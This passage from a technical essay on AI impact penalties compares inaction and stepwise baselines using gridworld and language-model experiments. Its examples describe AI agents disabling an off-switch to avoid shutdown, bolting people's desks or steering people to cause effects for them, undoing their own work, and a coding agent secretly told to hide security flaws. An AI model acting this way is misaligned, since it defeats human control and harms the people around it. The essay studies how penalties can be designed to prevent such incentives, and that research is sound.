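Their smallest example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. Action $a$ leads irreversibly from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and action $b$ keeps the AI in $x_0$. The baseline policy always takes $a$. In the restaurant example, $x_0$ is the world with the dish and $x_1$ is the world after the meal, so $a$ means letting the human eat and $b$ means withholding the dish.

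Let the two states be equally likely as future goals, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. In $x_0$ the bonus is $0.1\,(0.5+0.5\times0.9)=0.095$ per step. In $x_1$ it is only $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, because the task that needs the dish has become impossible. The totals are

$$W_{\text{let eat}}=0.095+0.05\,(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.545,$$
$$W_{\text{hold back}}=0.095\,(1+0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.95.$$

So the AI holds the dish back. In general, it does this whenever $F(0)>(1-\gamma)F(1)$, which in this example means whenever the next task has more than a 1 in 11 chance of needing the dish. This threshold falls as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

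To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second AI that follows the baseline policy from the start and is in state $s'_T$ at time $T$. The real AI gets the bonus for a task only when both AIs have completed it, so the exponent becomes the larger of $N_i(s_T)$ and $N_i(s'_T)$. In the example, the second AI has let the human eat the dish and can never complete the task that needs it, so the real AI no longer gets a bonus for keeping the dish available. Holding the dish back also leaves the real AI one step further from the other task. The total for holding the dish back drops to 0.5, while the total for letting the human eat it is still 0.545.

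The proof for deterministic worlds generalizes this. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as either, and $\gamma$ is below 1, so

$$\gamma^{\max\{N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T)\}}\;\le\;\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}.$$

The right-hand side is what the AI would get from task $i$ by following the baseline policy itself, since it would then always be in the same state as the imagined AI. The inequality holds for every task at every step, so it also holds for the total. Krakovna and colleagues show that in deterministic worlds this bonus creates the same incentives as the RR penalty, so the result also applies to RR with an inaction baseline.

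The result follows almost directly from the definitions. In a deterministic world, an AI that does nothing never departs from an inaction baseline. Any deviation measure that gives 0 for identical states therefore gives it a penalty of zero, the lowest possible. The argument fails under a starting-state baseline, because the world changes on its own and even an idle AI is penalized for those changes. It also fails when chance can make two runs of the same policy end differently.

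Krakovna and colleagues tested the bonus in a version of Sushi where the AI has to take a longer route to interfere by taking the dish. Agents that stored exact values in a table interfered an average of once per episode without the baseline and zero times with it, over 10 seeds. A small neural network that estimated the values, an approach better suited to larger worlds, interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it, over 50 seeds. The proof assumes exact values, so it doesn't rule out the network's remaining interference. The researchers used the largest $\beta$ that still let the AI do its task, which makes this a harder test than choosing the $\beta$ that produced the best behavior.

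### Switching off the AI

An AI that disables its off-switch also stops people from acting, because they can no longer switch it off. Its motive is the task reward it gains by staying on, which differs slightly from the motive in the restaurant example. The penalty fails if it doesn't outweigh that reward.

Turner and colleagues designed a gridworld in which the episode ends after two steps, too soon for the AI to reach its goal, unless the AI disables an off switch. The best outcome is for the AI to leave the switch alone and earn no reward. Krakovna and colleagues used the same gridworld. The table combines both groups' results for the main variants.

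| Penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, losses only | left it alone | disabled it | not tested |
| RR, all change | left it alone | left it alone | not tested |
| AUP, losses only | left it alone | disabled it | disabled it |
| AUP, all change | left it alone (Krakovna and colleagues); disabled it (Turner and colleagues) | left it alone | left it alone |

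The results in the inaction and stepwise columns fit the earlier argument for penalizing all change. The AUP variant without rollouts also disabled the switch, because a shutdown two steps away barely affects its single-step comparison.

The two groups disagree about AUP with a starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their AIs left the off switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues attribute their AI's failure to how the penalty handles delayed effects, and report that it left the switch alone only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best weight, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 in their comparison, so the disagreement may be about the weight more than the baseline. More generally, the starting state is a questionable baseline here because the AI was running when the episode began,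 which makes being shut down a departure from the baseline. The penalty can therefore give the AI a reason to resist shutdown, just as it can give the AI a reason to keep the dish from the diner.

Even the success of the all-change rule depends on how the designer models shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that their results with the inaction baseline don't carry over to another gridworld, where an interrupted AI gets stuck in place while the episode continues. Nayebi protects the off-switch with a separate objective instead of relying on the impact term. This objective is worth 1 if the button works and 0 if it doesn't, and it takes priority over the task.

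### When people respond to the AI

The formal definition of interference leaves out the task and therefore people's responses to it. Including the task gives an AI under the inaction baseline a new reason to stop people from acting, because that baseline penalizes the AI for their adjustments, as it did when the staff adapted to the relocated meeting.

Turner's forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* addresses this problem. An AI held responsible for everyone's actions, and for every small effect of its own, might take precautions as far away as its influence could reach. Turner partly attributes the problem to models that treat people merely as objects in the world.

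An invented example shows when stopping people from acting lowers an AI's penalty. The AI's task is to move the office printer to another room. If it moves the printer in its first step, the staff will drag four desks after it two steps later, so the desks are out of place from state 3 onwards. The AI could prevent this by bolting the desks to the floor. Each displaced desk counts as 0.2 and the bolts count as 0.3. The printer's position counts as 0 to keep the sums short, and differences in either direction count. The penalty applies at states 1 to 5 with $\beta=1$, and the rollouts use a discount factor of 0.9, as in the archive example.

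| Plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Move the printer and leave the staff alone | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| Move the printer, then bolt the desks | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| Bolt the desks, then move the printer | 1.5 | 0.30 |

Under the inaction baseline, the displaced desks add a penalty of 0.8 at each of three states, for a total of 2.4. If the AI bolts the desks down after moving the printer, the penalty is 0.3 at each of four states, for a total of 1.2. Stopping people from moving the desks halves the penalty because it keeps the office closer to how it would be if the printer had never moved.

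The stepwise baseline reverses this once the printer has moved. The AI receives a penalty of 0.65 at that moment for the reaction it foresees, and nothing it does later reduces that penalty. The desks' move is now part of what will happen if the AI does nothing, so preventing it counts as a further change, which adds 0.72 for the desks staying where they are and 0.30 for the bolts.

But the AI can bolt the desks down first. Nobody was about to move them, so it is penalized only for the bolts. When it then moves the printer, it forecasts no reaction from the staff, so the move adds no further penalty. The total penalty is 0.30, less than half the penalty for leaving the staff free to react.

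Krakovna and Turner argued about both kinds of restraint in an online discussion of AUP. Turner worried about combining RR with a penalty on all change. Anything new that people do in response to the AI makes some states easier to reach, so the AI would gain by stopping all of it. He thought this might be the most intense clinginess possible. His worry conflicts with the off-switch results, where only the penalty on all change worked.

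Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline was enough to keep the AI from restraining people after it had acted, because the baseline would by then include their reactions. She agreed that, before acting, the AI would still prefer actions that led people to change fewer things. She thought this was desirable on the whole, because the same property discourages an AI from setting off harmful chains of events and leaving others to take the blame.

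Turner accepted this, provided a reasonable person was applying the principle. He was concerned about plans like the third one in the table, where the AI constrains people's reactions beforehand as tightly as it can. He expected the problem to be milder for a measure that ignores the exact arrangement of the world. AUP, for instance, would assign almost no penalty to four displaced desks if they made no difference to what the AI could achieve. Even so, he thought cleanly removing the incentive to constrain people would require another safeguard besides the baseline.

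### Is freezing people too large an effect to pay off?

Krakovna raised a different objection in the comments on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*. Turner had argued that penalizing an AI for everything people do in response to it gives it a reason to put them in stasis. Krakovna doubted this, because stasis "is also quite a large effect". She thought the penalty might instead lead the AI to avoid undue influence on people, which would be good. In the office example, the AI might put the printer where nobody would have a reason to move a desk.

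Her objection is strong against freezing everyone. In the inaction baseline the staff go on answering letters and holding meetings, so an AI that froze them would be penalized for all the work they didn't do. The objection is weaker against a narrow restraint like the bolts, which prevent only a reaction that the baseline doesn't contain and leave the rest of the office's work alone. Under the inaction baseline, bolting lowers the total penalty unless the bolts themselves add more than 0.6, twice the figure in the example. For bolting in advance under the stepwise baseline, the limit is about 0.65. Whether a restraint is penalized more than the reactions it prevents depends on the deviation measure as much as the baseline. A measure based on the AI's own options may give a small penalty to a restraint that the staff would find outrageous.

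Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the AI a strong incentive to offset. He considered penalizing every departure from exactly what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. That might remove the motives for both stasis and manipulation, but he called it a different kind of clinginess because it ties the world to one particular history. Krakovna expected such an AI to be little use on complex tasks, where people want solutions they haven't foreseen, although a large enough task reward could outweigh the penalty. The main proposal in Turner's post is to stop penalizing the AI for people's reactions, which removes its reason to restrain people but leaves it free to do damage through them.

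### Tests with language models

Recent experiments have tried related penalties on agents built from language models. None of these penalties counts what people do in response to the agent, so the experiments can't test the argument about clinginess, which still rests on reasoning and examples. The gridworlds can't test it either, because the people in them follow a fixed script. The language-model experiments do show how much a penalty reduces the useful work an agent does, and how designers choose a baseline when doing nothing isn't an option.

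Overman and Bayati compare each action with a cautious alternative available in the same situation. A panel of weaker models scores both, and the penalty adds up the differences between the scores. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles near a target the user sets.

In one test, a coding agent proposed three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly instructed it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The least thorough fix was the baseline. With no penalty, the system accepted a flawed fix in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it accepted a flawed fix in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the baseline would have solved 12%, so at that target most of the safety came from falling back on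 the baseline.

Their other test used text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, in which a player can lie to, rob or betray other characters. The games have no no-op action, so Overman and Bayati used the available action that broke the fewest ethical rules as the baseline. In one game, with a target of 15%, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% while the average reward stayed about the same (54.0 without the penalty and 55.5 with it). This baseline represents the best available conduct, whereas Krakovna and colleagues wanted a baseline to represent only what happens by default. As with the stepwise baseline, the characters' earlier reactions are part of the situation in which both actions start. Later reactions count only if the panel considers them when scoring.

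*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies a setting closer to a world with several parties, where language-model agents grant each other favours, some of which can harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Part of the improvement therefore came from agents helping less. Unlike an impact measure, this penalty specifies the harm and the victim.

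The same experiments also gave agents information about the damage. An automatic check reported downstream errors that earlier edits had caused, and one version used a counterfactual comparison to identify the code responsible. With this feedback, agents could keep granting favours but choose safer ways to carry them out.

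## Why would the AI undo its own work?

An AI can lower its impact penalty by preventing other people from changing things, as it did with the bolted desks, or by reversing its own work, which is called offsetting. Under the inaction baseline, the AI may reverse the result its designers wanted. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

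### The vase on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Vase to test for offsetting. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards the belt's end, where it will break. The AI earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, and moving carries no penalty.

The AI takes the vase off the belt and collects its 50 points. In the inaction baseline, the imagined history where the AI did nothing, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. From then on, the AI incurs a penalty at every step because the vase is whole in the real world but broken in the baseline. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The vase then breaks, the real world matches the baseline, and the AI keeps the 50 points because the reward was only for the rescue.

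Whether the AI undoes its own work depends on the deviation measure. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vase is either safe beside the belt or broken, that the AI needs four steps to break a safe vase, and that nobody can mend a broken one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the broken state has a reachability of 1 from the baseline, where the vase is already broken, and $0.99^4$, or about 0.961, from the real world. RR averages this loss of 0.039 over the two states to get 0.020. The safe state has a reachability of 0 from the baseline and 1 from the real world, a gain that counts only under the all-change rule. The table compares these figures with what the AI did in the Vase world under the inaction baseline.

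| Deviation measure | Penalty per step in the simplified version, before weighting | What the AI did in the Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | 0.039 | put the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | left it safe |
| RR, losses only, discounted | 0.020 | put the vase back |
| RR, losses only, undiscounted | 0 | left it safe |
| RR, all change, discounted | 0.520 | put the vase back |
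| RR, all change, undiscounted | 0.500 | put the vase back |

Even 0.020 is enough to make the AI undo its work, because no other incentive opposes it once the AI has its reward. The undiscounted measures that count only losses avoid the problem. The AI could still break the vase after rescuing it, so the rescue closes off no options and incurs no penalty for the AI to offset. With AUP, the AI also put the vase back under the all-change rule, but left it safe some of the time under the losses-only rule. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the losses-only result to learning that had probably not settled.

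Every measure passed with the stepwise baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the baseline contains a whole vase too. Every measure also passed with the starting-state baseline, but only because the vase was whole at the start. The starting state for the robot that builds a car contains no car, so that baseline would give the robot a reason to take the car apart.

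Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their Offset gridworld, which uses the conveyor-belt vase from Krakovna and colleagues. Agents using either AUP or discounted RR with an inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt, while agents using the starting-state version or any stepwise version of AUP left it safe. Because the scenario is borrowed, this result does more to confirm the earlier calculation than to add new evidence.

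Using the undiscounted, losses-only version of RR to keep the inaction baseline has two problems. This version ignores every reversible effect, including an AI carrying a shared tool around all day, and it was one of the versions with which the agent disabled the off-switch. None of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues combined with the inaction baseline passed all four of their tests (Sushi, Vase, Box and the off-switch). AUP with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and the all-change rule passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests.

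### What the survivors do next

The difference between a whole vase and a broken one stays the same size. When the AI's work affects people, the difference from the baseline can keep growing, because those people go on to do things they don't do in the baseline.

Krakovna illustrated this in her discussion of clinginess with Turner. Suppose an asteroid is going to kill everyone and the AI deflects it. In the inaction baseline everyone is dead, so everything the survivors do afterwards departs from the baseline, and the AI has an incentive to offset it.

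Suppose, for example, that the survivors make ten lasting changes a year and each counts as 1. The penalty is 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 200 in the twentieth, for a total of 2,100 over the twenty years. A vase that counts as 1 would have added only 20. How the penalty grows depends on the deviation measure. RR cannot exceed 1 in a single step, so its penalty would level off, but it would still apply every year for as long as people were alive.

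The AI could reduce this penalty by stopping the survivors from acting, or by killing them. A related worry in the literature is that an AI might cure cancer and then kill as many people as it saved, to keep its overall impact low. Nobody has produced anything like this in an experiment, but it follows from the same comparison as the vase example, with people in place of the vase.

Offsetting can also hurt people when the AI only removes something it made. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change may do severe harm because others may have made decisions based on that change. Suppose an AI builds a footbridge, and over ten years families buy houses on the far bank. In the inaction baseline, there is no bridge and those families don't live there. Demolishing the bridge would bring the world closer to the baseline, and if the families then moved away, that would bring it closer still.

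The stepwise baseline removes this motive in both cases, because the AI is penalized only once, when it deflects the asteroid or builds the bridge. With rollouts, that penalty could be large enough to deter the AI from deflecting the asteroid, unless the designers give a large reward for the task.

### The open door and the red light

On this evidence the stepwise baseline seems clearly better, and Krakovna and colleagues recommended it in 2019. A year later they recommended the inaction baseline instead, because people want some offsetting.

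In one example, the AI's task is to go to the store, and it has to open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. People would want the AI to close the door behind it, which means undoing its own action.

Suppose the AI opens the door in step 1, the vase breaks in step 2 unless the AI closes the door, and the AI reaches the store in step 3. A broken vase counts as 1 and the door itself as 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 for the rollouts, the penalties are as follows.

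| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all change | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Under the inaction baseline, the vase is whole because the AI never opened the door. Leaving the door open adds a penalty of 1 at each of the last two states, and closing it avoids both penalties.

Under the stepwise baseline, the AI receives a penalty of 0.9 as soon as it opens the door. The penalty is calculated from a rollout in which the AI does nothing afterwards, so the forecast includes a broken vase even if the AI intends to close the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the AI receives no further penalty for letting the vase break. Closing the door doesn't cancel the 0.9. Under the all-change rule, it adds a penalty of 1.0, because a vase that would have broken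 stays whole.

Rollouts therefore give the AI a reason not to open the door, but no reason to close it afterwards. When the task requires opening the door, only a reason to close it again would save the vase.

The delayed effect may also come through other people. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna added that burglars might get in through the open door. Under the stepwise baseline, the burglary becomes part of what happens by default. The host, Daniel Filan, had devised a similar test, in which an AI builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution. People want the AI to clean up the pollution but keep the plant.

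Krakovna has also described a case in which an AI drives along a straight road and earns a reward for reaching the far end. It has to accelerate to start, and then the car keeps a constant speed if the AI does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light, and the car will hit them unless the AI brakes. With rollouts, the AI is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Near the crossing, doing nothing would lead to the collision, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, while braking probably does. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one where the car never left and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the AI has a reason to brake.

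Armstrong thought the case showed that an impact measure needs to account for what things mean to people, since a pedestrian's death matters in a way that startling a pigeon does not. Krakovna answered that the deviation measure should make that distinction, and that the baseline should give the AI a reason to reverse any delayed effect it has set up, large or small. Her answer seems right for this example. Weighting the pedestrian's death correctly in the deviation measure would increase the penalty for accelerating, but the stepwise baseline would still add no penalty for failing to brake.

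A commenter suggested comparing the results of braking and not braking with the world as it is now. The collision would then count as the larger change. Turner liked this idea but thought it would give the AI a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, because shutdown would be a large change from the current state, in which the AI is running.

### Which effects belong to the task

Krakovna and colleagues separate wanted from unwanted offsetting by asking whether the effect is part of the task's objective. An AI that rescues a vase shouldn't undo the rescue, because a safe vase is the purpose of the task. If it opens a door to get to the store, though, it should close the door again, since the open door was only a means of getting there. Lindner and colleagues make the same distinction between the consequences of finishing a task and the states that the AI passes through on the way.

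Neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline can distinguish effects the designers asked for from effects they didn't, because both compare states of the world, and a state doesn't show what the designers asked for. The inaction baseline rewards the AI for undoing both kinds of effect, while the stepwise baseline rewards it for undoing neither. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to specify which effects the designers want.

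Their 2020 experiments didn't test closing a door or rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, so this recommendation rests only on their argument. Tong and colleagues still chose the stepwise baseline in 2025.

The inaction baseline is also impractical in one respect, because the AI has to know how many steps have passed since the start to find the baseline state, whereas standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Krakovna suggested picking one state at random from the imagined history and using it throughout, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the AI's whole plan with doing nothing. Comparing whole plans requires a model of what every action would do, while rollouts only require predicting the results of inaction.

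### Rewarding the AI for as long as the task stays done

In the original Vase world, the AI is rewarded once, for taking the vase off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving it 1 point in every state where the vase is whole, and 0 otherwise. The AI would then lose future rewards if it broke the vase. It would get no reward for an open door under such a rule, so it would still have a reason to close the door.

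Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version of the world, the AI kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect the old reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the AI could never catch up with a vase it had put back. She now thinks the reward was badly designed and gives this test less weight.

The new reward works only if it is large enough. If the AI earns $r$ per step while the vase is whole and the deviation is $d$ per step, it keeps the vase safe when

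$$r>\beta d.$$

In the simplified version above, RR with the all-change rule and discounting has a $d$ of 0.52, so a reward of 1 per step protects the vase only if $\beta$ is below about 1.9. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights in 2019, and five were higher than that. In the asteroid example, $d$ rises by 10 a year, so any fixed yearly reward for keeping people alive would eventually be too small.

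The designers could raise the reward, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this weakens the penalty elsewhere. A reward high enough to stop the AI from undoing the task may also make it pursue the finished state regardless of side effects. For example, an AI that gets a large reward for every minute a greenhouse stays warm might keep the heater on even when the heat scorches the plants.

They also note that many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the AI earns its points gradually. Their last objection is that continuing rewards give the AI a new reason to resist being switched off. After rescuing the vase, an AI with a one-time reward would lose nothing further from shutdown, but one that receives 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, would lose about 100 points.

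Filan described a broader problem to Krakovna. People want a cure for cancer because of what patients will do with the extra years, and most of that is impossible to list beforehand. The AI might keep its penalty low by producing something that meets the written description of a cure but that nobody can use. To prevent this, the designers would have to reward all the good that follows from the cure. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult and thought the AI might need information about human preferences.

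She defends the approach by arguing that the reward should describe what to do and the penalty what to avoid, so it is fair to expect the reward to describe success. This is convincing when the task involves a vase, but less so when it involves a cure, a bridge or a deflected asteroid, because the value of those tasks lies mainly in what other people go on to do.

### Restarting the comparison after each reward

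When designers can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the AI receives a reward. The new baseline is what would happen from the current state if the AI did nothing from then on, so it still includes later events that the AI doesn't cause.

Restarting the baseline only when the AI receives a reward handles both the vase and the door. The AI is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, so the baseline restarts with the vase safe, and putting it back on the belt would count as damage. On the way to the store, the AI receives no reward until it arrives, so the baseline still starts from the house with the door closed. This gives the AI a reason to close the door.

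Restarting the baseline also helps in the asteroid case. If the reward comes when the AI deflects the asteroid, the new baseline starts with everyone alive, and whatever people do without the AI's further involvement appears in both the baseline and the actual outcome.

The method depends on the reward arriving at the right moment. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an AI learn. If the AI earned one for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the AI would lose its reason to close it. Krakovna therefore assumes that rewards are rare and come only for the task itself.

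Even then, an effect may continue after the AI gets its reward. If the AI is rewarded for finishing the power plant, the plant's later pollution becomes part of the new baseline. Krakovna would add rollouts at each restart, so that the AI is penalised for effects still to come. But that penalty gives the AI no reason to clean up the pollution afterwards, as with the open door. The restart also treats everything people do because of the finished task as default behaviour, including things the AI influenced them to do.

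Krakovna called this repair "a bit hacky" in the 2021 interview and said she had no good answer to what the right baseline is. Lindner and colleagues described offsetting as unsolved the same year and called for a new baseline that would prevent unwanted offsetting while still allowing the desirable kind.

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the AI plans a fixed number of steps at once and compares the plan with doing nothing for that many steps. The AI would close the door, because opening and closing it fall within the same plan, and it would have no reason to demolish a ten-year-old bridge. The Vase problem would remain, since the AI can rescue the vase and put it back within a few steps. Naiff and Goel think that unwanted offsetting over such short periods may not be too bad. However, the measure would also miss any effect that arrives after the plan ends.

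### Paying to restrict its own future choices

Armstrong found another way for an AI to manipulate the comparison. He calls an AI inconsistent over time if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. This matters because someone could repeatedly charge the AI for the restriction, and the AI would gain nothing it couldn't have had by acting differently.

His example is a robot that earns a reward for standing on a blue button. Its AUP penalty has one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one. A detour that stays farther from the red button takes 46 steps.

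Suppose the short route starts and ends 7 squares from the red button, and the auxiliary goal's value at $n$ squares away is $0.9^n$. Walking from 7 squares away to 3 raises that value from 0.478 to 0.729, and walking away again lowers it by the same amount. AUP penalizes both changes, so the penalties along the route add up to 0.50 before any discounting or scaling.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 14 turns without using any time, and that only the last step to the red button goes south. The earliest it could reach the button is then turn 15, which is worth $0.9^{15}$, or 0.206. Blocking itself therefore brings a single penalty of 0.27. Walking past the red button after that adds no penalty, because the robot would have to wait for the block to end wherever it stood. The total penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the robot would give up as much as 0.23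 to block a move it never intended to make.

Armstrong first presented this as a fault of the stepwise baseline, but his analysis shows that the same trick works with the other two. With those baselines, the robot compares itself with one that stays seven squares from the red button. It can avoid the penalty for moving closer by making sure it couldn't reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

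In a later post, Armstrong traced the cause to the deviation measure. AUP and RR both depend on what the AI could achieve if it chose its future actions as well as possible, so changing the available actions changes the penalty. A measure that only counted broken vases would not have this problem with any baseline. However, Armstrong noted that a robot that can't move south can also be described as being in a different state of the world. Under that description, the robot is technically consistent but still gains by putting itself in that state.

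Turner agreed that the inconsistency was a central problem for impact measures, though he thought the behavior might sometimes be useful if it led the AI to gain a narrow ability instead of a general one. The restriction could also involve someone else. For example, the robot could ask a colleague to lock the room with the red button for 14 turns, which would lower its penalty in the same way.

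## Does the stepwise baseline reward acting through other people?

When Ana destroyed the archive at the AI's prompting, the stepwise baseline without rollouts gave the AI no penalty. This matters most when the AI gains from what the person does. Suppose an AI earns 5 points once a shelf is empty, a vase stands on the shelf, and the impact penalty for a broken vase is 6 points. If the AI knocks the vase off itself, it scores $5-6=-1$, so it leaves the shelf alone. If it gets a person called Hugh to knock the vase off one step later, it earns the 5 points with no penalty, because by then Hugh will do it whether or not the AI acts again.

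The AI's motive for using Hugh comes from the task reward, not the penalty. The stepwise baseline penalizes the AI for earning that reward directly but not for earning it through Hugh. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this baseline prevents offsetting because it penalizes each change once, when the AI is also rewarded for it. If Hugh makes the change, the reward arrives when he acts, and at that step the AI has done nothing the baseline could penalize. Under this baseline, persuading a person works like Krakovna and colleagues' example of a delayed effect, in which the AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt.

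### A game with two players

Turner had deliberately tried to exempt people's choices. *Impact regularization*, an index of posts on Turner's website, dates the attempt to 30 June 2018, eleven weeks before the first post on AUP.

Turner began with a puzzle about who is to blame for a forest fire. An AI might light the fire, talk someone into lighting it, provoke someone into lighting it without meaning to, or start a long chain of events that ends with someone striking a match. In every case, the fire happens if the AI acts and doesn't happen otherwise. Turner suspected that people think some of these fires are outside their control only because they can't foresee the result. An AI that foresaw everything would not have that excuse, so it would have a reason to stop other people from doing things. He wanted a rule that penalized the AI for its own effects and left other people responsible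 for theirs.

The usual model has one agent, so Turner used a two-player game. The players are Hugh ($H$), who can stand for everybody except the AI, and the machine ($M$). Each can see what the other has done so far, and each can always do nothing. Their policies are $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$. An AI with policy $\pi_M^{:t}$ follows $\pi_M$ for the first $t$ steps and then does nothing, so with $\pi_M^{:0}$ it never acts. The set of side effects, immediate and eventual, of both players following their policies is $\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)$.

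Turner wanted to find out whether the problem had a solution even under ideal conditions. The setup therefore assumes that the AI can identify every agent in the world, predict all of them perfectly, and work out what would have followed if any of them had acted differently. It also assumes that the world divides neatly into objects, so "this vase broke" is either in the set or not. A better model of people wouldn't fix a scheme that fails under these assumptions.

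### Three ways to leave Hugh out

Start with a game that lasts one turn. The AI has a button that razes a city for 0.001 points and another that does nothing. Turner charges it for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)\setminus\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M^{:0}),$$

where the backslash means "whatever is in the first set but not the second". This is the inaction baseline again. It works because Hugh moves at the same time as the AI and has no chance to respond.

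In a longer game he does. Say the AI switches on a lamp, and Hugh, seeing the light, rings a bell that he would otherwise have left alone. Nobody rings the bell in the history where the AI does nothing, so the subtraction leaves it on the AI's account. Turner thought this ignored Hugh's right to change his mind. He wrote $\pi_H|\pi_M$ for what Hugh would do on seeing the AI carry out its policy, and put that version of Hugh into the comparison:

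$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)\setminus\text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\ \pi_M^{:0}).$$

Now the AI does nothing in the imagined history, but Hugh behaves as if the lamp had come on. He rings the bell in both the real and imagined histories, so the measure counts only the lamp as the AI's impact.

This works as long as Hugh's options don't depend on what the AI has done, as with the bell, which was always within reach. Turner's counterexample is a vase that Hugh can break only after the AI has pushed it to the left. The AI pushes it, and Hugh decides to break it. In the imagined history, Hugh makes the same swing but hits nothing, because the vase never moved. The vase is broken only in the actual history, so the AI is penalized for Hugh's decision.

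Turner's next idea was to go through the AI's moves one at a time. For each move, the AI compares what would follow if it stopped just after the move with what would follow if it stopped just before. It is penalized for any effect that appears only when it makes the move. This version fails when the AI pushes a vase off a table and catches it, as it was always certain to do. If the AI stopped just after the push, the vase would smash, so the AI is penalized for a breakage that never happens.

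The repair is to keep only those effects that also occur, at the same time step, when the whole plan runs. In set notation the finished rule is

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)\ \cap\ \bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M^{:t})\setminus\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M^{:t-1})\Bigr].$$

The square brackets hold the comparison for move $t$, the large union sign collects the results for all $T$ moves, and $\cap$ discards everything that doesn't actually happen. With a single move, the rule reduces to the first formula. The number of simulations grows with the number of moves, not with the number of people.

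The match must be exact, including the object and the time step. If an asteroid is about to flatten a town, an AI that flattens the town a day early is still penalized, because the damage happens at a different time and in a different way.

### Does the rule really exempt Hugh?

Turner concluded that the rule solves clinginess because it penalizes the AI for its own effects and not for Hugh's. Whether it does depends on how Hugh behaves in the simulations.

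In the earlier vase example, the push happens in step 1 and the vase breaks in step 2. If the simulated Hugh can see the push and respond, and the simulations run past step 2, the vase breaks in the simulated history with the push, as it does in reality, and survives in the one without. The rule therefore penalizes the AI for Hugh's choice, which Turner was trying to avoid.

One way to exempt Hugh is to end each comparison before he acts. Another is to have him act in both simulations as if he hadn't yet seen the AI's latest action, so he leaves the vase alone in both. By the next comparison, both histories include the push, so he breaks the vase in both and the breakage cancels out.

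Krakovna took the rule to exempt human reactions from the penalty. She objected in the comments that it would also exempt anything else the AI sets in motion, such as a vase on a conveyor belt, because by the time the effect happens it is already part of the baseline. Turner replied that both simulations continue indefinitely, so the AI is penalized once for each side effect it causes, and he added a clarification to the post.

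That deals with the belt, but it makes Hugh's case harder. If the simulation runs indefinitely and Hugh can respond within it, it includes his reaction along with everything else. To follow every consequence of the push except those that pass through Hugh, the rule needs a list of which parts of the world are people and has to treat their responses differently from a belt's. It therefore relies on the assumption that the AI can pick out every agent. Krakovna would have replaced Hugh's policy with one for the whole environment, since other processes also react to what an AI does. But if the rule exempts Hugh's reactions, that change would exempt the belt's too.

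### Restricting people or steering them

Turner found a trade-off. If the measure penalizes the AI for everything that follows from its actions, the AI benefits from restricting what people can do. The inaction baseline has this problem, and he thought a measure with no counterfactual was even worse. Exempting people's choices lets the AI benefit from steering them, because the measure does not penalize it for what Hugh does at its prompting. The exemption therefore assumes that nobody can corrupt Hugh, and Turner thought the measure becomes useless to the extent that the AI can manipulate him.

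Turner doubted that anyone could keep the exemption and add a penalty for manipulation without building human values into that penalty. He compared two cases in which the AI acts and Hugh then breaks a vase he wouldn't otherwise have broken. Hugh is held at gunpoint in the first case and has his own reasons in the second. The effects may be the same apart from the gun. Penalizing the AI for eliminating Hugh wouldn't be enough either, because the AI could still coerce him in other ways.

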